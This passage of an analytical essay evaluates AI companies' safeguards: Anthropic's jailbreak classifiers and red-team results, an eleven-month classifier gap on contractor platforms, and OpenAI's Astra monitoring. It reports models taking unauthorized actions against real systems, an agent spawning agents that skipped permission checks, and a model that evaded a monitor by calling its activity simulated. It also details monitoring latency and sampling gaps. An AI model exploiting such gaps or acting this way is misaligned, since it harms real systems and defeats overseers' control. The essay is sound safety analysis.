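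The jailbroken answers were also less detailed. On a scale that counted important details, they averaged about 4.8 points across the eight questions, compared with 7.0 for an unguarded model. Anthropic concedes that much of this gap probably exists because people moved on as soon as they had a passing score. On one question, the jailbroken answers scored higher than the unguarded ones.

A small trial provides better evidence that jailbreaks make a model less useful. Anthropic divided 24 people with scientific backgrounds but no biology experience into three groups of eight and asked them to plan how to acquire a dangerous virus. One group had only internet search, another had an unguarded model, and the third had a guarded model and an expert's jailbreak for it. The jailbreak group did about as well as the internet group, even though Anthropic gave it an extra day because of technical problems.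 The group with the unguarded model did significantly better than both. With groups this small, a moderate benefit from the jailbreak could easily have gone unnoticed, and Anthropic warns against assuming that other jailbreaks reduce a model's usefulness as much.

None of the large red-teaming exercises tested the system that Anthropic released. The production classifiers were smaller, and Anthropic had set them to raise fewer false alarms, so it warned that they might be easier to beat. At launch, they also covered only biological weapons, while the public challenge had been about chemical ones. To narrow this gap, Anthropic ran automated tests on a near-final version:

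| Test set | Share the classifiers blocked |
|---|---|
| General biology questions related to weapons (WMDP) | 64.6 percent |
| Virology questions (VCT) | 72.3 percent |
| Exchanges from Anthropic's own trial of attack planning | 100 percent |
| 25 dangerous questions, disguised with many known jailbreaks | 99.7 percent |
| Successful attacks from an earlier bug bounty | 98.3 percent |

The first two results are lower partly because those question sets leave out the most dangerous material, so a good classifier should let some of the questions through. An earlier system that had withstood thousands of hours of red-teaming scored 93.1 percent on the bug bounty attacks, five points below the new one. The new system's score is a good sign, but people had designed those attacks to beat an older system. The test shows that the new classifiers stop old attacks, but it doesn't measure how long a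 person would need to find a new one.

### How quickly Anthropic can fix a jailbreak

Anthropic's argument relies heavily on responding quickly to new attacks. In one experiment, it split about 16,000 prompts from earlier red-teaming by date, used a language model to generate variations on the older attacks, and trained a classifier on them. The success rate of the newer attacks fell from 11 percent to 0.53 percent. Building the classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one or two hours, although deploying it could take days. The retrained classifier also blocked more harmless material, with the rate rising from 17.9 to 21.5 percent on some specialized question sets.

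The experiment shows that a fix can work against attacks that were not in the training data. But those attacks predated the retrained classifier, so the experiment did not test the fix against people trying to beat it. Anthropic accepts that some future attacks will get around this kind of defense entirely and could take weeks or months to address.

From all this, the company predicted that a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on at most one day in every five to ten, or 37 to 73 days a year. How useful this is to an attacker depends on whether the days are consecutive. An attacker who needs weeks of continuous help gets little from a jailbreak that works for only a day, but 37 consecutive days might be enough for much of a project.

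Anthropic's first results from actual use were mixed. In February 2026, it reported that it knew of no publicly available universal jailbreak for these classifiers since May 2025, which was better than it had predicted. Its outside firms had not found any in private forums either, but the company could not tell whether none existed or the firms had not gained access to the right forums. Finding none is only as reassuring as the search was thorough. Jailbreaks that testers reported privately took longer to fix than the company had hoped, though it did not publish the times, and it was still working on the most recent one.

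Anthropic nevertheless concluded that it met its strong-argument standard for known weapons, and that the risk was "very low but not negligible." The absence of public jailbreaks supports this conclusion, but the slow fixes count against it, because fixing jailbreaks quickly was one of the main reasons for expecting them to be rare. According to thezvi, the company changed its February rating from "very low" to "low" in August.

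### Rating the severity of a bypass

A company that learns of a jailbreak has to decide how urgent it is. In 2026, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating cybersecurity jailbreaks, from CJS-0 (information only) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Anthropic developed the draft with partners from its Glasswing project to give companies and governments common terms for discussing jailbreaks.

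Reviewers score a jailbreak on four questions and add up the scores:

- Capability gain: how far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have?
- Breadth: how many kinds of attack does it work for?
- Ease of weaponization: how much skill and effort does it take to turn the method into a working attack?
- Discoverability: how easily can an attacker find or obtain the method?

A jailbreak with no capability gain is automatically rated CJS-0. Reviewers can raise the total, for example if no fix is likely soon, but they cannot lower it. The ban on lowering scores is a sensible protection against a company explaining away a high rating, though the company can still choose low scores for the four questions.

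Because capability gain depends on what else is available, a jailbreak can become less severe even if the model doesn't change. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw at that time would have been severe. Today, every scanner detects it, so the same jailbreak would rate CJS-0. The lower rating makes sense for Log4Shell, but the rating also falls when a competitor releases a model that can find the same flaws without a jailbreak, even though attackers as a whole have become more capable.

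A method can score zero for discoverability if it takes months of specialist work to find or if a trusted tester keeps it secret. But someone else could still find the method the tester kept secret. Having several groups of testers search separately may help the company estimate how likely that is.

The scale could help rate whether safeguards are adequate if companies reported how many jailbreaks they found at each level and how long each one kept working. A CJS-3 jailbreak that lasts a day may matter less than a CJS-2 jailbreak that lasts four months. The draft covers only cybersecurity so far, which leaves the biological jailbreaks relevant to Anthropic's ASL-3 claim without a public rating of this kind.

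### Jailbreaks that company testing missed

According to *Claude 4 You Safety and Alignment*, a post on LessWrong, the outside research organization FAR AI found a simple universal jailbreak for Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards in a six-hour test soon after Anthropic activated them. The fastest successful participant in Anthropic's public challenge had needed an estimated 33 hours.

The two figures are not directly comparable, because the systems and questions differed and a universal jailbreak can still produce poor answers. However, Anthropic had warned that its production classifiers might be weaker than the ones in the challenge, and a six-hour jailbreak is what one would expect if they were. In the invented example above, a drop from 50 hours to 5 quadrupled the expected number of successes.

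According to thezvi's account of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, the UK AI Security Institute was much better at finding new jailbreaks than the company's other channels, including its bug bounty. thezvi sees no reason to think the institute is close to the limit of what attackers could find.

These findings complicate any estimate of attackers' effort based on the bounty. If bounty testers take 50 hours to find a jailbreak and institute staff take 10, the developer has to decide which group real attackers resemble. A novice working alone probably resembles the bounty testers. The institute's figure is the safer choice for a criminal group that hires specialists, or for a novice who can buy a jailbreak from a specialist.

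Anthropic can fairly reply that it invited these tests and fixed most of what they found. Its planned internal red team would be a real improvement, but the team's goal of outperforming the bounty participants is modest if the institute already does so by a wide margin. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* acknowledges that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defenses. The case for the safeguards requires only that breaking them takes long enough, and that each break lasts a short enough time, to stop most novices.

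### Whether tests predict what attackers will do

A red team can be less effective than the attackers it stands in for, even when its members are more skilled, if they are less motivated. Employees who own shares in the company may not want to delay a release, and contractors on a flat wage may lose interest. Clymer and colleagues propose hiring people with a record of beating safeguards, paying them bonuses for success, dropping the weakest performers, and excluding anyone with a stake in the developer. They would also give testers at least the information and resources that a novice could have, including money to buy jailbreaks.

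With those rules, it is reasonable to assume that the average tester is better than the average novice, whom Clymer and colleagues define as having little relevant experience and less than $30,000. The assumption is weaker for large groups. A company might employ 20 testers while thousands of hobbyists try to jailbreak the model for fun, and one hobbyist could be better or luckier than all 20 testers and post the result. Clymer and colleagues therefore have the red team search the internet after release. For cyberattacks, the assumption can be wrong even for individuals, since some attackers are professionals with years of practice.

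Participants in Anthropic's bug bounty work on the same eight biological questions, so they can learn what a good answer looks like and stop when they have it. This probably makes their task easier than an attacker's, which would make the test conservative. But a company could gradually make its classifiers very good at those eight questions and less good at others. Anthropic also found that some questions are easier to get past the classifiers than others, so results on eight questions are an uncertain guide to the rest.

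Attackers also get better with practice. When Anthropic ran its first large tests, few models had classifiers of this kind, and few people had practiced against them. The company expected jailbreakers to develop techniques for such systems, and expected its own defenses to improve as well. It had some evidence that its defenses would improve, because training classifiers against one type of jailbreak also helped against types not included in the training. Only repeated tests can show which side improves faster, and repeating the same test with the same people would miss much of the improvement.

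Records of real misuse can supplement the tests. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including some involving biology. Only one of them used the company's most capable models, Fable and Mythos. This might mean that the stronger safeguards on those models discourage attackers, that attackers prefer cheaper models, or that the company fails to detect the more skillful attackers. The cases show that Anthropic's detection sometimes works, but they can't be used to estimate how often it fails.

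The argument also assumes that attackers need help for weeks. If a novice could get a good plan from one long conversation and then carry it out alone, fixing a jailbreak within days would be too late. Anthropic acknowledges this possibility but provisionally left such attacks out of its main analysis. It argues that someone with months to spend would gain much more from repeated advice, and that the classifiers also block short exchanges. Both points are plausible, but Anthropic is less confident in its safeguards against these attacks.

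A test applies only to the safeguards in place at the time. In May 2025, Anthropic called offline monitoring "an important backstop" and listed it among the measures that met its requirements for layered defense and for monitoring. Nine months later, it had made offline monitoring a lower priority because the results weren't useful enough to act on. It had also changed its classifiers repeatedly, partly to cut costs. The company could still learn of jailbreaks through its bug bounty and outside firms, but a reader who relied on the 2025 case would have overestimated the role of offline monitoring.

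Anthropic says it generally runs a dedicated bug bounty before significantly changing the classifiers. It also sends identical test prompts to its own servers, Amazon's and Google's to check that the classifiers block the same material on each. These are good practices, and they would be more convincing if the company published the results with the date and version of each system. Even then, they wouldn't cover traffic that never reaches a classifier. Some contractors' traffic bypassed the classifiers for eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

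## Safeguards that were rated adequate but were not running everywhere

Red-team results measure how well a classifier works only where it is running. Suppose a classifier stops 99.9 percent of dangerous requests in tests but covers only 99 percent of a company's traffic. If dangerous requests are equally common in covered and uncovered traffic, the classifier misses 0.1 percent of those in the traffic it covers, and all of those in the other 1 percent get through. In total, about 1.1 percent of dangerous requests get through (0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01), eleven times the rate in tests.

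If a safeguard runs on a share c of dangerous requests and stops a share s of those, the share of all dangerous requests that gets through is 1 − s × c.

| Strength | Share of dangerous requests covered | Share that gets through |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9 percent | 100 percent | 0.1 percent |
| 99.9 percent | 99 percent | 1.1 percent |
| 99.99 percent | 99 percent | 1.01 percent |
| 99.9 percent | 99.9 percent | 0.2 percent |
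| 99.9 percent | 90 percent | 10.1 percent |

Making the classifier ten times stronger hardly helps, because nearly everything that gets through does so where the classifier is off. Raising coverage from 99 to 99.9 percent cuts the total that gets through by about four fifths. In the last row, attackers have heard about a gap that carries 1 percent of the traffic and send a tenth of their requests through it. A gap of the same size can be almost harmless if only trustworthy people use it. A company therefore needs to know who uses an uncovered route as well as how much traffic it carries.

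### Eleven months without classifiers

AI companies pay people to talk with their models and judge the answers, then use those judgments in training. At Anthropic, many of these people work for outside vendors and reach the models through separate human-feedback platforms. In its August 2026 Risk Report, the company disclosed that its biological classifiers had not blocked anything on these platforms between May 2025, when it released its first model under ASL-3, and April 2026. During that time, about 50,000 people had access and produced roughly 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web.

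The cause was a setting that Anthropic intended only for internal use but that was present on traffic from the platforms. It stopped the classifiers from blocking dangerous exchanges and the system from recording what they would have flagged, so no flags from this traffic reached the staff who review them.

The lack of flags could have pointed to the problem. If even one exchange in 100,000 normally set off a flag, the platforms should have produced about 1,330 flags, or roughly four a day. An alarm for busy routes with no flags might have exposed the problem within about a week. Anthropic might also have found it by sending test prompts through the feedback platforms, as it already does with its own servers, Amazon's and Google's.

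The exchanges may have been a small share of Anthropic's traffic, but the company knew little about the workers who took part in them. The vendors vetted these workers, and Anthropic concedes in its report that many vendors could not have screened out even the novices ASL-3 is supposed to stop. Most of the workers could hold open-ended conversations with a model, not just rate a fixed set of answers. Anthropic thinks someone who wanted help with a weapon could probably have got a job at one of the vendors before April 2026, for instance as a red-teamer.

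In October 2024, Anthropic planned to use careful vetting to make up for looser safeguards. But on the feedback platforms, the classifiers were off and the vetting was poor.

Anthropic published its first Risk Report in February 2026, nine months into the gap. The report covered the exemptions that the company had granted deliberately, including those for up to 10,000 people at one life sciences company. It omitted the feedback platforms, which had five times as many people, because Anthropic had not thought of them as a possible source of the risk. Outside review did not catch the omission, since METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research, not the one on biological weapons.

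### The search for misuse

Because it had no records from the classifiers, Anthropic had its model Claude Sonnet 5 check every user message in the transcripts the company still held from the platforms for the affected period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who use the same infrastructure, and 378 came from exercises in which people deliberately tried to get harmful answers. Staff read the other 62 and a random sample of 30 from the 378. They found a handful of conversations that might have served either a harmless or a harmful purpose, but no clearly concerning misuse.

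The red-teaming transcripts are the weak point. Anthropic thought an attacker might have taken a red-teaming job, and such an attacker would have left transcripts among the 378. Staff read only 30 of these and found no misuse, but at 95 percent confidence, as many as 34 of the 378 could still have involved misuse. Reading all of them would have taken little work compared with searching 133 million exchanges. Even that might not have settled the matter, because an honest tester and an attacker would ask much the same questions.

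The search also depends on how often Sonnet 5 misses harmful content. Anthropic could measure this with the red-teaming exercises, since it knows which ones were meant to produce such content and could count how many of those Sonnet 5 missed.

Still, a few overlooked conversations would probably not give someone enough help to build a weapon. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. This reasoning relies on the same assumption as ASL-3 as a whole, that a novice would need help over weeks or months.

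### The contractors with an API key

The contractors who obtained an API key in spring 2026 also got it through the human-feedback platforms. This route stayed open for several weeks. For roughly two of those weeks it gave access to Claude Mythos Preview, and the biological classifiers did not block anything during that time.

Anthropic's 90-minute response time excludes the weeks before an outsider alerted the company. The contractors had reached the models through the vendor's environment, so safeguards on the service that customers use could not have stopped them. Anthropic reviewed the logs and judged the risk low. thezvi agrees that weapons work was unlikely and worries more about distillation, in which someone collects a model's answers to train a rival model.

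### What the corrected rating shows

Anthropic changed its February rating for known chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low" after discovering the gap. It had found no misuse and doubted that the gap had made any difference, but the discovery made it think it more likely that there were "other, similar issues unknown to us". A rating has to allow for gaps that nobody has found, and Anthropic now had evidence that its February rating had allowed too little for them. It is hard to say how much more it should allow, because neither label has a number attached.

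People who favor periodic reviews can count this as a success. Anthropic could have fixed the setting in April without telling anyone, but it published the numbers, the cause and the poor state of the vetting. It also issued a new rating and corrected its earlier one. thezvi was skeptical of the Risk Reports at first but changed his mind because they disclosed much that the company could have withheld. Anthropic says it published these failures partly to prompt other developers to look for the same gaps, and The Next Web notes that no rival has released anything comparable about its own safeguards.

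The less favorable reading is that the February review could not have found the error. Its evidence came from people attacking classifiers that were switched on, from outside firms looking for jailbreaks on forums, and from the bug bounty. Even if all of this evidence had been perfect, the platforms would still have been unprotected. It is also unclear whether the second review found the problem. The gap closed in April, four months before the August report appeared, so the report may have disclosed a problem that staff had already found in other work.

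The August report is good evidence that Anthropic will publish bad news about itself, but much weaker evidence that the current ratings are right, because an error like this one could last most of a year before anyone corrected it. After this episode, thezvi says that if someone told him they had got around the classifiers, he would think there was a good chance they had found a route that had no classifiers, rather than a jailbreak.

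A better check would start from the models instead of a list of known products. Staff could find every account and key that can reach a model, use each one to send a harmless test request that should trigger the classifier, and count how many requests the classifier blocks. This would estimate coverage without depending on anyone remembering that the feedback platforms existed. Anthropic could publish the figure without helping attackers much, as long as it fixed the failed routes first and did not identify them.

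### Models that broke out of tests

Some gaps are deliberate. Testers who want to know how well a model can hack need a version without cyber safeguards, so they rely on a sealed test environment to keep it away from real systems. In the summer of 2026, these environments failed at more than one organization.

OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face breach in July prompted Anthropic to search about 141,000 transcripts of its own cybersecurity tests. On July 30, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained access to real systems without permission. The Claude models did not have to escape, as OpenAI's had, because an outside evaluator's environment was connected to the internet by mistake, although the models' instructions said it was not. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that it had relied largely on one layer of defense, the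 configuration of the environment, when it needed several.

The UK AI Security Institute reported a related incident on August 4. Its testers had given the models internet access on purpose. In 10 of 122 runs of one exercise, models took unauthorized action against real targets, according to ai.rud.is. Claude Mythos 5 took most of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

Anthropic's first search had also been incomplete. A letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, asked whether the company could affirm that the three incidents were the only ones. In September, Anthropic reported a fourth incident from January, in a set of transcripts that the first search had missed. The company found it in August while gathering material for METR, which is conducting an independent investigation. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, more than 3,000 times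 as many as before, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. Anthropic found no other case as serious.

Anthropic already had safeguards that could have prevented these break-ins. It ran its monitoring tools on the first three incidents and found that the classifiers on its public Fable 5 model would have blocked all of them. The company had turned such classifiers off for the tests, which is normal, but had not replaced them with an equally good barrier. One newer monitor, which reads transcripts after the fact, would have missed the worst incident even with full coverage. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, so the monitor classified the activity as causing no real harm.

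Much of Anthropic's monitoring also covered only samples. The company generally checked a sample of its test transcripts afterward, and ai.rud.is reports that the incidents occurred in a kind of traffic sampled at 0.2 percent. If a model takes 100 dangerous actions and each is sampled independently at that rate, the chance of sampling at least one is about 18 percent (1 − 0.998^100). At the 25 percent rate Anthropic used for some coding agents, the chance would be about 94 percent with only ten such actions.

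Other traffic had no monitoring. The August report describes an employee who gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic neither logged nor monitored this employee's AI use. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started other agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs, which is how staff found out. Anthropic believes the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this.

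Anthropic raised its rating for the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" after the July and August incidents, although it thought its arguments probably still supported "very low". One of those arguments is that monitoring would reveal a seriously misaligned model. thezvi objects that Anthropic had failed to notice real break-ins until events at OpenAI prompted it to look.

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported on August 19 that Anthropic said its safeguards prevented the behavior that might call for a pause like OpenAI's. Twelve days later, Anthropic described narrower pauses of its own. It had paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models and, briefly, its own tests. It had also paused the riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

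The developer restarted the internal tests after building a classifier that blocks escape attempts before they run, ends the task and alerts a person. It also moved high-risk tests to stronger isolation. Outside evaluators had to commit to new practices, such as confirming that an environment is sealed before each evaluation and stating in the instructions what the model may access. Most reinforcement learning had resumed by August 31, but some high-risk environments still needed a manual review or a better classifier.

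Less serious cases continued to come to light. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes models that got around access restrictions or submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact.

### OpenAI's slowdown of Astra

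OpenAI was already responding to the Hugging Face breach, which did not involve Astra, when it announced on August 7 that Astra might have Critical cyber abilities. A model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that OpenAI might be the first leading developer to commit to slowing one of its own models because of cyber risk.

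OpenAI's first pause came right after the breach, when it stopped its most advanced models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to execute code, then reviewed each type of work before letting it resume. These restrictions were in addition to the two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models intended for release. On August 18, many Astra workloads had still not been moved to more secure systems, and safety and alignment work had priority.

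OpenAI also extended its monitoring. Before the breach, it had focused on internal use of its best models and on its largest reinforcement learning runs, which it considered the riskiest. It had not monitored every training run or other use in which a model had tools. OpenAI made the new system mandatory for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. After August 7, it required the system for all use of Astra with tools.

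In the new system, detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the first suspicious sign. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. Even if everything works, a model could have about an hour before it is paused, which is a long time for a capable hacker. The monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the models it monitors, so wide coverage is expensive and a company in a hurry has a reason to trim it.

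OpenAI let work resume on the grounds that each workload met the new security requirements. Before its largest planned run, it also required evidence from smaller runs that the safeguards worked and that the model behaved as intended, but it did not specify how much evidence would be enough.

OpenAI released Astra in September on the grounds that its safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk. The safeguards had to stop malicious users and "rapidly detect and contain" harmful actions that the model might take on its own. OpenAI applied the second requirement to internal development as well as to the released product. It also limited access to Astra's strongest cyber abilities. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company acknowledged this would prevent some legitimate security work.

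OpenAI said that tests it ran after the Hugging Face breach indicated that the safeguards on its products at the time would have prevented it. It gave this as a reason for confidence in Astra, whose safeguards are stronger. If this is correct, it is good evidence that the product safeguards were strong, but it also implies that OpenAI was not using them where the breach began.

The requirement to monitor all use of Astra with tools addresses that problem more directly than a better refusal rate does. But gaps in coverage can go unnoticed, as they did on Anthropic's feedback platforms. OpenAI could test whether it would notice a gap by having staff start a harmless Astra run outside the monitoring system and timing how long detection takes.

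## Comparing ratings between companies

In August 2026, Anthropic rated the risk that its models would help people make known chemical or biological weapons as "low". Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* rates the risk that remains from one of its models in the same field as "moderate or lower". These labels do not establish whose safeguards are better, because each company wrote its own scale and "moderate or lower" includes low risk. The ratings also differ in scope, since Meta's covers a single model in a chat interface and Anthropic's covers every model it has released.

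### What two ratings need in common

Readers can compare two ratings fairly only if both concern the same capability threshold, threat actor, scope of systems, test and date, and use the same standard of sufficiency. A mismatch on one of these points can easily affect the ratings more than the real difference between two companies does. For example, Anthropic's ASL-3 classifiers blocked 64.6 percent of one test set and 99.7 percent of another. If two companies with identical classifiers had each published one of those figures, the one reporting 64.6 percent would have looked far worse. Dates matter because safeguards can improve a lot between models, as OpenAI's did with Astra.

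Anthropic's ASL-3 and OpenAI's safeguards for models at its High threshold are natural to compare because both are meant to stop novices from making known chemical or biological weapons.

| What must match | Anthropic's ASL-3 | OpenAI's safeguards at High |
|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | Significant help for people with, for example, undergraduate science degrees | Meaningful help for novices, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered |
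| Threat actor | Novices with a jailbreak, and most non-state thieves | Malicious users, with no particular thief named |
| Scope of systems | All released models that need ASL-3, except for exempt users | The deployments that a Safeguards Report covers |
| Test | Mainly the time people need to find a universal jailbreak | Chosen by staff for each route to harm |
| Date | Reviewed every three to six months | Reviewed before a deployment, unless an older report already covers the risk |
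| Standard | A strong argument that catastrophe does not become significantly likelier | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |

OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds are close enough that a model over one would probably be over the other, at least for now. But OpenAI measures a model's help against the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic gives no baseline year for known weapons. If Anthropic compared its models with the AI publicly available in 2026, it might conclude that they add little help, while OpenAI concluded that the same models add a lot.

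The companies differ more over theft. Anthropic specifies which thieves it means to stop and excludes insiders who can reach the weights. OpenAI doesn't specify any, but its controls include screening staff and monitoring them for unusual activity, which could hinder an insider. Anthropic has similar controls, and might look weaker on insiders in a quick comparison mainly because it published what its standard does not cover, so deducting points for stated exclusions would reward companies for being vague.

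### What five companies disclose

Google DeepMind comes closest to using RAND's scale directly, but it has added a level of its own. Since April 2026, it has recommended "Security Level 2+" for models that give significant help with weapons or cyberattacks. This level starts from RAND's SL2 and adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers, the two groups that SL3 is supposed to stop. It is hard to say how much stricter it is than SL2. Google DeepMind also adopts RAND's goals and principles but not its lists of measures, so a company that has completed RAND's SL3 list and one that follows Google DeepMind's SL3 have done different things.

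These levels are minimums that Google DeepMind recommends to the whole field. It writes that its own systems' security "may commonly exceed" them, but does not claim to have reached any particular level. SL2+ and ASL-3 also cannot be ranked, because ASL-3 should stop most criminal groups but excludes the best-placed insiders, while SL2+ addresses both groups to an unstated degree.

Meta replaced its framework in April 2026, as announced in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* bases its thresholds on catastrophic outcomes from cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control. Before adding safeguards to Muse Spark Contemplating, Meta could not rule out "high risk" from chemical and biological weapons. It relied on safeguards that it had already tested for an earlier model and that it describes in the *Muse Spark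 Safety & Preparedness Report*. That report also covers weight security and red-teaming, but its red-team results are about harmful behavior in general.

xAI, now called SpaceXAI, has no procedure linking the crossing of a threshold to release decisions, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute therefore considers the thresholds effectively non-binding.

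Outsiders have tested some of these safeguards. In July 2026, the nonprofit FAR AI tried the same attacks on models from every company in the table except Meta, and published the results in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). The security firm Irregular tested how well a Meta model can hack for *Assessing Muse Spark 1.1 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, but did not measure how well Meta's safeguards work.

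| Company | Attacker or danger, and security level named | Evidence published | Outside check of safeguards | Undisclosed or missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Novices and most non-state thieves under ASL-3; roughly SL4 recommended for novel weapons and automated research | Risk Reports, red-team results, ten security controls | FAR AI found no universal jailbreak; auditors certified security procedures | Caveats on six of the ten controls |
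| OpenAI | Novices at High; no thief or RAND level named | Safety overviews and refusal rates | FAR AI found no universal jailbreak; auditors certified security procedures | Performance the safeguards had to reach |
| Google DeepMind | People with low to medium resources; SL2+, SL3 or SL4, depending on capability | Test results and mitigation plans | FAR AI jailbroke Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 | Which body accepts the residual risk |
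| Meta | Catastrophic outcomes in three fields | Red-team results and an account of weight security | Irregular tested hacking ability, not safeguards | Measurable thresholds |
| SpaceXAI | Thresholds with no procedure linking them to release | Some capability tests, but no data on automating AI research | FAR AI jailbroke Grok 4.5 for $58 | Answers to the Future of Life Institute's survey |

The outside checks are much more informative about jailbreaks than about theft, for which the table has only the auditors' certificates.

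Counting reported jailbreaks would not help much, because companies differ in how easily outsiders can report them, and a company with no reports may have excellent safeguards or just no way to receive reports. Gleave and co-authors write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that only OpenAI and Anthropic provide a concrete way to report jailbreaks, although the Future of Life Institute credits Meta with bug bounties that cover catastrophic risks.

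### Scorecards based on published documents

For the summer 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's index, seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas. In safety frameworks, the area closest to this subject, Anthropic received a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. Each reviewer decided how to weight the four indicators in this area, and the institute averaged the reviewers' grades.

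These grades mostly measure what companies publish about their safeguards. One indicator concerns the safeguards themselves, but reviewers had to judge it from documents, survey answers and news reports. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and that poor transparency is difficult to tell from poor practice. It did not assess how well companies protect their model weights, because they rarely disclose enough information.

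The grades also depend on what was public when the institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3. Anthropic did not disclose the gap on its feedback platforms until August, so the reviewers could not have considered it when they gave the company a B-. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, two Chinese developers, each received a D- for safety frameworks, although neither had published one. The institute says their ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation.

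The institute's grades for current harms draw on tests of models, including benchmarks for resistance to misuse. But they also reflect privacy, watermarks and military work, so they do not provide a separate score for safeguards against weapons.

SaferAI, a research nonprofit, ranks companies' published safety frameworks and last updated its ranking in July 2026. Because it rates documents, a company could do well by describing good safeguards that it has not fully installed. SaferAI's ranking and the Future of Life Institute's scorecard are also not independent. The institute's own reviewers did the scoring, but they used SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence, so if both put the same company first, the second result adds little confirmation.

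METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve policies and records which elements each contains, but doesn't grade the companies. This helps readers find what a policy omits. However, it counts a policy as covering weight security whether the policy aims to stop opportunistic thieves or states. It also uses version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company replaced in February 2026.

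### The same attacks on four models

FAR AI measured each model's safeguards by estimating how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a given field.

| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | $58 across all fields, $24 for cybersecurity alone |
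| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | None found; probably more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | None found; probably more than $14,000 |

The top and bottom of the table differ by a factor of at least 240, so the method alone is unlikely to explain the gap. The test cannot rank Fable 5 against Sol because it produced only a minimum price for each. The prices are also based on an attacker who makes little effort. For some models, experts found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks.

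This is a much fairer comparison than companies usually offer. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for Astra mostly compares the model with GPT-5.6 Sol, which shows whether OpenAI has improved but not how it compares with Anthropic. Outside results also become outdated quickly. OpenAI released Astra only five weeks after FAR AI published its test of Sol.

But the price of a jailbreak measures only the strength of a safeguard, and adequacy also depends on how much the jailbroken model helps an attacker. Suppose 1,000 people would each spend $58 to jailbreak a weak model that raises each person's chance of building a weapon by one in a million. The expected number of weapons rises by 0.001. Suppose only ten people would each spend $14,000 to jailbreak a stronger model that raises each person's chance by one in a thousand. The expected number then rises by 0.01, so the model that costs about 240 times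 as much to jailbreak is ten times as dangerous. FAR AI's ranking would show whose safeguards are more adequate only if the models were about equally capable.

The test also doesn't cover theft or gaps in where safeguards apply. A model could do very well on it while contractors used the same model on a platform with no classifiers.

### One assessor inside four companies

In May 2026, METR published its first Frontier Risk Report. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had given it access to their most capable internal models and to confidential information, such as how the companies used those models themselves. METR could also read the models' chains of thought, the reasoning they write out before answering, according to METR's summary, reposted in Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*.

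METR studied whether AI agents might deliberately cause harm inside the companies that build them, looking at the agents' abilities, their reasons for misbehaving and the monitoring meant to catch them. It concluded that agents in internal use plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without people knowing.

This design makes the companies easier to compare because one assessor, METR, studied the same danger at all four over the same period, using information that public scorecards lack. METR could have noticed, for example, that one company monitored its agents much more closely than another.

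METR did not publish a ranking of the companies. It wrote a private report for each one and let the companies approve which confidential evidence it could publish. Its main public conclusion is about AI companies as a group. That conclusion concerns agents that act on their own, so it does not rate safeguards against people seeking weapons or trying to steal model weights.

Giving companies a say over the evidence is a weakness, since they have the most reason to withhold whatever makes them look bad. But METR probably could not have got this access without a similar arrangement, and its published conclusion was not flattering. Voluntary participation is a bigger problem for comparing companies. SpaceXAI, whose safeguards did worst in FAR AI's test, was not among the four that took part.

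### Commitments that depend on competitors

Anthropic has made three promises that depend on what it knows about its competitors. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, meaning models over its threshold for automated research:

- If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay its work as needed until it has one or loses its lead.
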